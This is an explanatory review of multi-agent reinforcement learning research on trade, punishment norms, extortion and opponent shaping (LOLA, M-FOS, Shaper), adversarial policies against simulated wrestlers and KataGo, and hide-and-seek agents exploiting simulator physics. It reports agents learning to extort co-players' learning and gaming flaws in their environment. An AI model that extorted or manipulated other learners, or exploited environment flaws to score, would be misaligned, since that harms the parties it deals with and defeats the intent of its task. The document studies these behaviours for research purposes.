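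Some agents became merchants on a map where walls separated regions with different prices. Eight agents started in a neutral region. When its trees grew fruit at half the normal rate, none of them bought the fruit they specialised in growing. At a quarter of the normal rate five did, and at a tenth seven did, though one hardly at all, and they sold much of what they bought. Scarcity led these agents to resell fruit, whereas in Gathering it led agents to attack. A merchant profits from a difference in prices, but each trade requires a matching offer from the other agent, so the profit alone is not evidence of exploitation.

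Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed the safeguard of automatic exchange. They report that when Johanson and colleagues let agents drop and pick up fruit, the agents learned not to give any away. In Garbus and Pollack's Trading Game, four agents gather fruits and greens by day and earn ten times as much per step for eating both together as for eating either alone. A heavy penalty for being in the dark keeps them around a campfire at night, where they can drop food and pick up what others have dropped.

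After a long period without trade, the agents learned to swap food. Two partners stand one square apart, each drops half a unit of food, and they change places to collect it. The distance gives an agent time to take its food back if its partner cheats. Garbus and Pollack took control of individual agents and tried to cheat, either by taking food without offering any or by taking back an offer before collecting the partner's. They failed against every partner in four training runs. But when they controlled an outsider, it stole from seven of the eight pairs at least once.

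In a fifth run, the agents found a different arrangement. One agent, Pink, had a patch of greens to itself, while Blue and Orange shared a patch of fruits. Before trading with Blue, Pink dropped some greens away from the trading spot. Orange went to collect them and didn't interfere with the trade. To test whether this mattered, Garbus and Pollack took control of Pink and didn't drop the greens for Orange. Orange then stepped between the traders and got in position to take Blue's fruit before Pink could reach it.

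Pink's gift of greens to Orange has been compared to tolerated theft, a term from research on food sharing for letting others take food because it isn't worth defending. The behaviour appeared in four of fifteen runs, ten of which had unequal amounts of the two foods. The test is good evidence that Orange interfered because the gift was missing, though it comes from a single run. Orange gained from its ability to spoil a trade, which comes close to exploitation, but Pink may have lost little because it had more greens than it needed and got to trade undisturbed.

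### Using the beam to enforce a rule

The beam can also deter harmful behaviour if agents fire at whoever breaks a rule. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a game with 24 kinds of berry. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, every further berry is worth 1 point to that agent instead of 4. Without a rule, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the harm came too long after they ate it.

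The researchers then made eating the poisonous berry a violation. An agent that ate one was marked by a change of colour that the other agents could see. Firing normally took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from its target, but a shooter that hit a marked agent also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked co-players, then became better at hitting marked ones. They began to avoid the poisonous berry only after that, when the threat of punishment had become credible.

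Adding a second rule, against eating a harmless berry, made enforcement more reliable. It gave agents more violations to practise punishing, and they later ate fewer forbidden berries even though two kinds were now forbidden. Unlike groups with both rules, groups with only the useful rule sometimes went back to hitting unmarked agents. The extra rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, and the gain may have faded partly because punishing a harmless act reduced reward.

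Köster and colleagues set both the rules and the reward for enforcing them. Enforcers were maximising their own reward, and each violation gave them a chance to earn 15 points. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let agents learn the rule from one another. When an agent has a co-player within range, firing counts as disapproval and not firing counts as approval, and every agent can see a record of these choices. Each agent trains a network to predict what the group disapproves of, and receives an added incentive to punish in line with those predictions.

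Patterns of punishment that arise early by chance spread through the group. In two games, this reduced free-riding and raised agents' returns. But the mechanism reinforces whatever the group already punishes, so the resulting rule may be worse than another the group could have adopted, and an agent that punishes the same behaviour as its group may not be protecting it.

### When an attack helps the group

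A fine costs the group something immediately, so it has to prevent a larger loss. The payoffs in these games give the size of that loss:

| Hit | Immediate cost to the group | Loss it must prevent to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Fine in Harvest | 51 points | At least 52 future apples |
| Fine for a marked agent in the berry game | 20 points | Poisoning that would spoil at least seven berries |
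| Fine for an unmarked agent in the berry game | 55 points | At least 19 spoiled berries, though the target has broken no rule |

A fine in Harvest can save more reward than it takes away if it protects a patch early enough. At that game's slower regrowth rate, a patch of twelve neighbouring places produces at most 0.45 apples per step, so it needs about 115 steps to make up for the 52 apples' worth of reward lost to the fine. A fine that saves such a patch halfway through a 1,000-step episode could save several times that amount. Near the end, too few steps would remain to make up the loss. If over-harvesters learn from the fine, it also protects patches in later episodes, and the group needs fewer fines.

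Tagging takes a picker out of the orchard, which helps only when there are too many pickers. Late in the training of the commons game, the group did best when five of the twelve agents tagged, but every agent had a selfish incentive to tag, so there was more tagging than was good for the group.

Agents would achieve the same thing without fighting if they showed restraint. When Caftory and colleagues rewarded PPO agents for episodes that combined a large harvest with little tagging, peace improved and efficiency did not fall.

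## Can an agent exploit the way its co-player learns?

A co-player that learns from reward changes its behaviour according to the rewards it receives, so an agent can influence what the co-player learns. One way is to play a fixed strategy that makes cooperation the co-player's best option but gives the agent most of the gains. In other methods, the agent predicts the co-player's next policy update, or learns from experience how to steer many updates in a row.

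### Extortion by a fixed strategy

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, analysed an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. They found strategies that remember only the last round and yet force the two players' average scores to satisfy

own score − P = χ(co-player's score − P),

whatever the co-player does. The number χ is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, the extortioner always gains three times as much over mutual defection as its co-player does.

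The table shows one such strategy, with C for cooperation and D for defection. In the third column, cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0.

| Last round (extortioner's move first) | Probability of cooperating next | Change from its last move | (Own payoff − 1) − 3(co-player's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| CD | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| DC | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

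Over a long game, the extortioner must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, so the changes in the third column average zero. Every entry in the last column is 26 times the entry beside it, so that column also averages zero. This is the relation above with χ = 3. The co-player can change how often each outcome occurs but not this average. Press and Dyson also proved that a longer memory doesn't help the co-player.

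Against a co-player that always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. It averages 41/11 (about 3.73) a round, and its co-player averages 21/11 (about 1.91). If the co-player always defects, both soon get 1 a round.

No reply earns the co-player more than the 21/11 it gets from constant cooperation. Long-run scores are always a mixture of the four outcomes in the payoff table. For any given extortioner score above 3, the co-player scores most when the mixture contains only mutual cooperation (3, 3) and lone defection by the extortioner (5, 0). The enforced relation allows only one such mixture, which gives the extortioner 41/11 and the co-player 21/11.

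With χ = 5, the extortioner scores 3.94 and its co-player scores 1.59. As χ grows without limit, the extortioner's score approaches 4.33 and its co-player's approaches 1, which removes the co-player's reason to cooperate. With χ = 1, the split is fair, and tit-for-tat is one strategy that enforces it.

Press and Dyson simulated a co-player that adjusted its strategy in small steps to raise its own score, much as a naive policy-gradient learner does. With χ = 5, the co-player eventually gave the extortioner the highest possible score in all ten runs they show. A co-player that understands the situation can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, and hope for a better offer, but this is pointless if the extortioner's strategy never changes. In the laboratory games of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate computer players outscored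 generous ones when the games were long enough and the human players knew they faced a computer.

Extortionate strategies do badly against each other. If both players enforce χ = 3, each must gain three times as much as the other. This is possible only if neither gains anything, so both get 1. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, extortionate strategies don't come to dominate evolving populations.

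### Looking ahead to the co-player's next update

LOLA, the learning rule of Foerster and colleagues, needs no ready-made strategy. Instead of treating its co-player's policy θ₂ as fixed, as a naive learner does, a LOLA agent assumes that the co-player is about to take a naive learning step, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, and tries to raise its own return after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For small steps, this gives the update

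θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to each agent's own policy, and δ and η are the two agents' step sizes. The term δ∇₁V₁ is the naive update. In the added term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in its co-player's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which the co-player learns.

A small example shows what the added term does. In a long prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, suppose agent 1 always defects after a defection by its co-player and cooperates with probability k after a cooperation. If the co-player cooperates in a fraction y of the rounds, the average payoffs are

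V₁ = 1 + (3 − k)y and V₂ = 1 + (3k − 1)y.

The co-player learns to cooperate more if k is above 1/3, and it learns faster the larger k is. A naive agent 1 still lowers k, because reciprocating reduces its own reward. LOLA adds 3η(3 − k) to the gradient for k. This term is always positive and outweighs the naive term while the co-player rarely cooperates, so agent 1 learns to reciprocate out of self-interest.

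Self-interest doesn't make agent 1 reciprocate fairly, though. Once its co-player always cooperates, agent 1 earns 4 − k, so it does best with k just above 1/3. With k = 0.6, it gains 2.4 over mutual defection and its co-player gains 0.8, the same three-to-one split as under extortion with χ = 3. A far-sighted agent would return favours generously while its co-player was learning to cooperate and less generously afterwards.

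A LOLA agent looks only one update ahead. In the experiments, its co-players benefited too. In Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 a round and the naive learner −1.54. A naive learner averaged −1.99 against another naive learner.

The researchers also tried to exploit LOLA with a version of it that expects its opponent to make a LOLA update instead of a naive one. This agent got an average reward of −1.17, slightly less than the −1.14 of the ordinary LOLA agent it played.

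LOLA needs the co-player's policy parameters and the gradients of its return. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that pairs of LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. When each agent had to estimate its co-player's parameters from its behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%. Picking up coins regardless of colour would give 50%.

### Learning to steer a learner

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) extended the look-ahead to a co-player's whole course of learning. Its method, M-FOS, treats each complete game as a single move in a "meta-game". After every game, the co-player updates its policy by its own rule and the M-FOS agent chooses its own next policy. In the matrix games, M-FOS is trained to maximise its total return over 100 such updates, so it can give up reward early to influence what its co-player does later. M-FOS doesn't need access to the co-player's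 learning rule, although in these games it observes the co-player's current policy.

In the prisoner's dilemma with Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner became cooperative, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection.

The naive learner scored below the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. Extortion alone can't push a co-player that low if the co-player plays its best response. The naive learner fell below −2 because each update moved it only part of the way toward the best response, and M-FOS had changed its policy again by the time the learner caught up.

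To remove this advantage, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a co-player that was given M-FOS's next policy and took a thousand gradient steps toward the best response. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, and the two players' payoffs lay close to the straight line that Press and Dyson's strategies enforce, so M-FOS had learned extortion without being programmed to.

M-FOS also beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only when trained with a genetic algorithm. The researchers also trained it with PPO and reported the better result for each pairing. With PPO, M-FOS averaged −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, which is close to mutual cooperation. LOLA is therefore exploitable, but an agent that learns to shape others won't necessarily discover how to exploit it.

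### Shaping in larger grid games

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) simplified M-FOS into Shaper, a single network with a memory. Training consists of trials, each a series of episodes. The co-player updates its policy after every episode, while Shaper's weights change only after the whole trial. Shaper can use its memory of the current episode to retaliate and its memory of earlier episodes to follow how the co-player is learning.

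In one test with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the co-player stopped learning after two episodes. Shaper switched to exploiting the co-player's now-fixed policy and averaged a reward of −0.8 per round. A version of Shaper without memory of earlier episodes didn't adapt and averaged −1.25.

The largest games were versions of matrix games played on a grid. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, players collect Cooperate and Defect coins and then fire a beam to start an interaction. A player with one Cooperate coin and three Defect coins cooperates with 25% probability. Early in each trial, Shaper picked up almost all the coins, particularly the Defect coins, which left mostly Cooperate coins for its co-player. The co-player earned some reward with these and learned to collect more of them.

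The table compares naive learners paired with each other and naive learners paired with a shaping agent. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Game and shaping method | Two naive learners | Shaping agent | Its naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA | −1.99 each | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS | −1.98 each | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, Shaper | −2.0 each | −0.1 | −2.8 |
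| Coin Game, M-FOS | 4.25 each | 44.26 | −24.62 |
| Coin Game, Shaper | 0.47 and 0.26 | 4.63 | −3.35 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, Shaper | 5.56 each | 22.44 | 21.49 |

The shaping agent gained in every row, but its co-player gained only in the first and last. Shaper's scores in the repeated prisoner's dilemma are what two players would get if one always cooperated and the other defected in 90% of the rounds. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, by contrast, a naive learner did almost four times as well beside Shaper as it would have beside another naive learner.

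The game and the method don't fully determine who benefits. When Khan and colleagues trained M-FOS by an evolutionary method in their own version of the Coin Game, it scored 3.13 and its co-player 2.27, and both did better than two naive learners playing each other. In the 2022 experiment, M-FOS's co-player did worse than it would have in a game between two naive learners.

The Coin Game is also poor evidence that an agent can shape a co-player's learning in a complex way. Khan and colleagues found that a practised agent could stop a beginner from learning simply by reaching every coin first. To check this, they paired beginners with practised agents that had learned naively. The practised agents scored only 0.70, and the beginners scored −0.30.

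But a shaping agent with no memory scored 5.44 while its co-player scored −4.17, a gap about as wide as Shaper's. The agent could often infer a defection from the current positions, so it didn't need to remember one. For instance, if both players and a coin are on the same square, the players have probably just gone for the same coin.

### When both sides try to extort

Two fixed extortioners hold each other to a payoff of 1, the payoff for mutual defection. If either could learn, it would become more cooperative. It would earn more than 1 by sometimes cooperating after a mutual defection, because the payoff relation that its co-player enforces gives it a share of any gain.

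*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) attributes cooperation between shaping agents to the pressure they put on each other. A self-interested agent does best against a naive learner by extorting it, but when two agents capable of extortion meet, each pushes the other's policy toward cooperation. Training therefore has to include both naive learners, which give agents a reason to learn extortion instead of constant defection, and other shaping agents, which turn that extortion into cooperation.

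The learning rule proposed by Meulemans and colleagues credits an action with rewards in later episodes, after the co-player has updated its policy. A naive learner typically updates on a batch of games played in parallel, so an action in one game affects the update only slightly. But the learner then uses the updated policy in every game, so the rule counts later rewards across the whole batch. Meulemans and colleagues argue that M-FOS gives the current game too much weight, which can mask the benefit of shaping the co-player's learning.

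Mutual pressure doesn't guarantee that both agents will give way. Suppose each player in Press and Dyson's game must either extort with χ = 3 or always cooperate. The average payoffs are:

| | Co-player always cooperates | Co-player extorts |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent always cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1.91, 3.73 |
| **Agent extorts** | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs form a game of Chicken, in which one player can hold out until the other gives in, but both do badly if both hold out. Real learners can also adopt policies between holding out and giving in, so the outcome depends on how they learn.

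In Lu and colleagues' experiments, two M-FOS agents learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01 each. Their training began with naive co-players and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. LOLA agents did much worse in a version of Chicken where each player lost 100 points in a collision. Each drove straight to try to make the other swerve, and they averaged −85.96.

Agents trained only against naive learners can also score poorly against each other. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament between M-FOS, Shaper and several other methods. In Chicken, where swerving guarantees at least 1 point a round, M-FOS and Shaper each averaged about 3.9 against a naive learner, but only 0.06 and 0.26 against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, M-FOS scored 3.88 against a naive learner,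 but M-FOS and Shaper scored only 1.42 and 1.35 against each other.

Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues. In their reconstruction, agents learned to shape naive learners, but training with a mixture of co-players failed. The original code isn't public, so the failure may come from the reconstruction rather than the method.

### Extorting a co-player that adapts during the game

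*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the effect of mixed co-players, without using separate naive learners. Its agents are networks with a memory, which can adapt to a co-player during a game without changing their weights, an ability called in-context learning. A co-player can extort such an agent within a single game, much as it can extort a naive learner over many games.

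The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, both agents got 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected, while a lone defector got 2 and its co-player −1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies with random probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Agents had to work out from the moves alone which kind of co-player they faced.

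Weis and colleagues tested the standard policy-gradient method A2C and predictive policy improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the moves and rewards in a game. The agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours moves that lead to higher predicted rewards. Across ten random seeds, agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other.

They then tested the proposed explanation in three steps:

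1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify the strategy it faced and to reach the best response within a game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by making it cooperate for a smaller share of the reward.
3. They let two of the resulting extortioners play and learn together. Each drew more cooperation from the other within a game, and the weight updates then reinforced this cooperation.

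The two learning methods produced different results in the last two steps. In the second step, the PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 a round, more than its co-player but slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25. In the third step, pairs of A2C extortioners moved toward cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later returned to mutual defection.

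Two ablations ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents trained only with each other, not with the fixed strategies. In the other, they met the same mixture of co-players but were told at the start of each game whether the co-player was a learning agent and, if not, what its probabilities were.

Telling agents who they face is the more informative change. These agents still met fixed strategies that return cooperation, so meeting such strategies can't be enough to produce cooperation between learners. But they no longer needed to infer a co-player's behaviour during the game, the ability that makes an agent open to extortion. Removing the fixed strategies is harder to interpret for PPI, because the researchers also replaced its network's initial training data.

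These agents cooperated with other learners, but not with every kind of co-player. Partway through training, they tried to extort their co-players at the start of a game, then cooperated more with other learning agents. When they recognised a fixed strategy that didn't resemble tit-for-tat, they mostly defected.

### Rewarding a co-player for what it did earlier

Advantage Alignment obtains reciprocity from a simpler formula. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, start from the advantage of an action, which is how much better the expected return is after the action than it was before. An ordinary policy-gradient method makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at step t with

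A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ(Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ)A²ₜ,

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k. The terms have the following meanings:

- A¹ₜ is agent 1's own advantage at the current step. On its own, it gives the naive update.
- The sum in brackets adds up agent 1's past advantages, with older ones counting for less. It is positive if play has gone better than expected for agent 1 so far.
- A²ₜ is the co-player's advantage at the current step, so it is positive if what happens now is good for the co-player.
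- β sets how much weight shaping gets, and γ is the discount factor.

The product of the two advantages gives four cases:

| Agent 1's past | Current action helps the co-player | Current action harms the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | More likely | Less likely |
| Worse than expected | Less likely | More likely |

For example, let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +3 for its co-player. If agent 1's advantage in the only previous round was +2, then A* = −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 3 = 3.86, and agent 1 becomes more likely to cooperate. If it was −2, then A* = −5.86, and agent 1 becomes less likely to cooperate.

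The formula assumes that a co-player chooses an action more often when it expects a higher return from that action. Agent 1 can raise this expected return by treating the co-player well after the action, so it rewards actions that have helped agent 1 and penalises those that have hurt it. Duque and colleagues proved that, under a technical condition on the policies, LOLA's added term can also be written as a sum of products of the two agents' advantages.

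In 16-round prisoner's dilemmas, the agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat across ten seeds. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect couldn't exploit them. They could have gained by exploiting the agents that always cooperate, as M-FOS exploits naive learners, but they did not.

The method requires agent 1 to estimate its co-player's advantages, which takes information about the co-player's rewards. The added term also vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't push two agents toward cooperation if they already always defect. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the prisoner's dilemma experiment, for which no code is available, and none of their six runs reproduced the result. Researchers have since applied shaping to language models, using Advantage Alignment in *Learning Robust Social Strategies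 with Large Language Models* (2025) and a meta-game like that of M-FOS in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025).

### A route to cooperation or to better exploitation?

Foerster and colleagues presented shaping as a way for self-interested agents to reach cooperation. The results for M-FOS made others more cautious. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* points out that M-FOS extorts weaker learners whenever it can, without any extra incentive to do so. However, how M-FOS uses its ability to steer a learner depends on its reward. When the researchers rewarded it for the average reward of both players, it led every co-player they tested to full mutual cooperation.

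The article also suggests that extortion would disappear if every agent used M-FOS, because M-FOS cooperates with itself. The tournament results weaken this argument. M-FOS cooperates with copies of itself after training on a schedule that includes them, but agents trained only against naive learners did badly against one another. It would help for every agent to use M-FOS only if the agents had also learned to deal with other shaping agents.

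Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, combines exploitation and cooperation in a single agent. It learns an update rule that needs only the agent's payoff table and the history of play, not the co-player's policy or rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5 and R = 3, DUOS scored 3.96 against a naive learner, which scored 0.90. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds and DUOS in 16%.

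A control experiment shows that the naive learner was responding to how DUOS changed its policy. When the researchers replayed the games with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds.

Two copies of DUOS averaged 2.93 each, close to full cooperation. But this is weak evidence that self-interest leads shaping agents to cooperate, because training credited each copy with the average of both copies' returns. DUOS also failed to shape its co-players in the Coin Game, where the rule it learned was almost the same as ordinary policy-gradient learning.

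When only one agent can shape its co-player's learning, the co-player's main protection is to learn well. Against pure extortion, a co-player that finds its best response still earns more than it would from mutual defection. Naive learners in the M-FOS and DUOS experiments earned less than that because they adapted too slowly. But faster learning can't secure an equal share, because giving in is the best response to an extortioner that won't change.

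To get an equal share, a co-player would have to make extortion unprofitable. The Cooperative AI Foundation article suggests refusing to deal with extortioners or reporting them to an enforcement agency. It also notes that some people punish extortioners even when this hurts themselves, which can make the extortioners demand less. None of the learning algorithms that M-FOS exploited behaved this way.

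## What does exploitation look like when one side must lose?

In a zero-sum game, the players always have a reason to attack each other, so the question is how an agent wins. Its policy may be good against almost anyone, or it may work only against an opponent with a particular weakness. A high win rate against a single opponent could come from either kind of policy.

### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

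A policy's exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent scores against it than that opponent would score if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, perfect play means choosing each move a third of the time, which averages 0 points.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent that always plays paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the opponent averages 0.25 a round. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors would average −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25.

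But an opponent that always plays paper is even easier to exploit, because it loses every round to scissors. Perfect play avoids this risk but wins nothing from the player who favours rock. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes a compromise called a restricted Nash response, which assumes that the opponent follows a predicted strategy with some probability and otherwise plays as it likes. If that probability is 80%, the best strategy here is to play paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third:

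| Strategy | Average against the player who favours rock | Average against a best response | Average if the prediction holds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | 0.17 | −0.33 | 0.07 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 | 0 |

Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only in fairly small games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports exact values for five, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden information. Go, with about 10¹⁷² possible positions, is far too large. For games this large, researchers train a new agent against a frozen policy. The new agent's winnings give a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, since a better agent might win more.

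*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied this test to an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by playing against copies of itself (self-play). New agents won about 1 unit a round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. Self-play had made the agent harder to exploit, but the new agents could still beat it.

### Wrestling in simulation

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal et al., 2017) trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to compete in a world with realistic physics. In its sumo game, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. The winner gets 1,000 points and the loser gets −1,000. In a draw, both get −1,000, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum and neither side gains from stalling.

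The agents first had to learn to stand and move, so the researchers rewarded these skills directly for the first 10–15% of training and phased that reward out. The agents then learned tactics that the researchers had not directly rewarded. The humanoids learned a stable fighting stance and used their heads to knock opponents over. In one run, an agent learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. In a penalty shoot-out game, the kicker learned to feint by moving quickly left and right before shooting.

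The wrestlers learned at least some general skill. The researchers put a sumo agent alone in a wind it had never met in training and compared it with an agent trained only to walk. In the weakest wind tested, the wrestler stayed up for an average of 372 steps and the walker for 179. In the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95. But agents trained for a very long time became too specialised in beating the opponent they trained with, and did poorly against opponents from other training runs.

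### Hide-and-seek and its faulty physics

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) puts one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, each hider gets 1 point if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. For the first 40% of an episode, the seekers can't move and nobody scores. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

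The reward never mentions boxes or ramps, but each side learned to use them against the other side's latest strategy:

| Approximate episodes of training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
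| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The length of this sequence depended on how much the environment varied. With no walls, one agent per team and fixed starting positions, only two stages appeared. Training on hide-and-seek first gave agents only a modest advantage on three of five other tasks, such as locking boxes in a certain order, and no advantage on counting hidden objects or building a shelter.

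Riding a box, which the researchers call "box surfing", works because of a shortcut in the simulation. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, even when it is off the ground. If it stands on a box and holds on to it, the box moves too. In *emergent tool use*, its own summary, OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers didn't know the environment allowed some of the strategies. Packt Hub reports that, in the same research, hiders also abused the contact physics to push ramps out of the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp at a wall at the right angle.

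Tactics such as box surfing exploit a flaw in the simulator rather than in the opponent. Changing one while keeping the other fixed distinguishes the two kinds of flaw. If the simulator allowed agents to push only against the ground, box surfing would stop working against every opponent. If only the hiders improved, the flaw would remain, although hiders with enough time could lock the boxes to prevent its use.

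The rules can also make an opponent helpless. In a variant where seekers collected food and hiders had to protect it, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move, and walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a fort around the food. No change to the seekers' policy could have prevented the trap, because the rules kept them from moving.

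### Attackers that win lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for weaknesses in the opponent itself. They froze the policies of the agents that Bansal and colleagues had released and trained new agents to beat them. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number its victim had trained for. Attackers could see what the victim did but not the inside of its network.

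Their clearest result comes from a game where a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the games. The attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues "blinded" the runner by replacing its view of the blocker's position with a fixed value:

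| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | About 1% |

Blinding the runner hurt it against a normal blocker but almost completely protected it from the attacker, so the attacker had won through what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it. An unfamiliar sight alone wasn't enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games. The attacker must therefore have found particular positions that upset the runner's policy. The runner may have been unprepared for them partly because the original reward gave a successful blocker 1,000 points if it was standing at the end and 0 if it wasn't.

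The attack was weaker in sumo, where an attacker loses as soon as it falls. One attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and its victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, attackers won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. Attacks on the ants, which have fewer joints for an attacker to pose, were even less effective.

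Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate in the running game from 87% to about 10%. But a runner trained only against the attacker could no longer play well against a normal blocker, and one trained against both lost to the normal blocker slightly more often than before. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers, which won at least as often as the first had, though they had to trip the runner instead of confusing it.

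This test is harder to interpret when the players should cooperate, because an attacker can ruin any partnership by not doing its part. In one experiment in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), ordinary attackers reduced every victim's reward to zero this way. A method that rules out such sabotage found a real weakness in another policy. That policy earned 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the attacker, because it relied on its partner always passing it clockwise.

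An attacker does not have to be one of the official players. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added a third party to tasks in the video game StarCraft II and in simulated driving. On four StarCraft maps, the victims' win rates fell from at least 95% to at most 10%. In an intersection task, the rate fell from 72% to 28%.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

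The wrestlers and runners were clumsier than people, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested attacks on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory, and can capture their opponent's stones by completely enclosing them. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses moves with a neural network, usually combined with a search through possible continuations. The attackers could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but they could query KataGo's network to predict its moves.

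The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass when KataGo was behind under the scoring rules from its own training, then passed too, which ended the game. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

They then trained a second attacker against the protected program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. Searching more positions before each move helped KataGo, but not enough:

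| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | None | 100% |
| Protected | 4,096 | 96% |
| Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original | 1 million | 82% |
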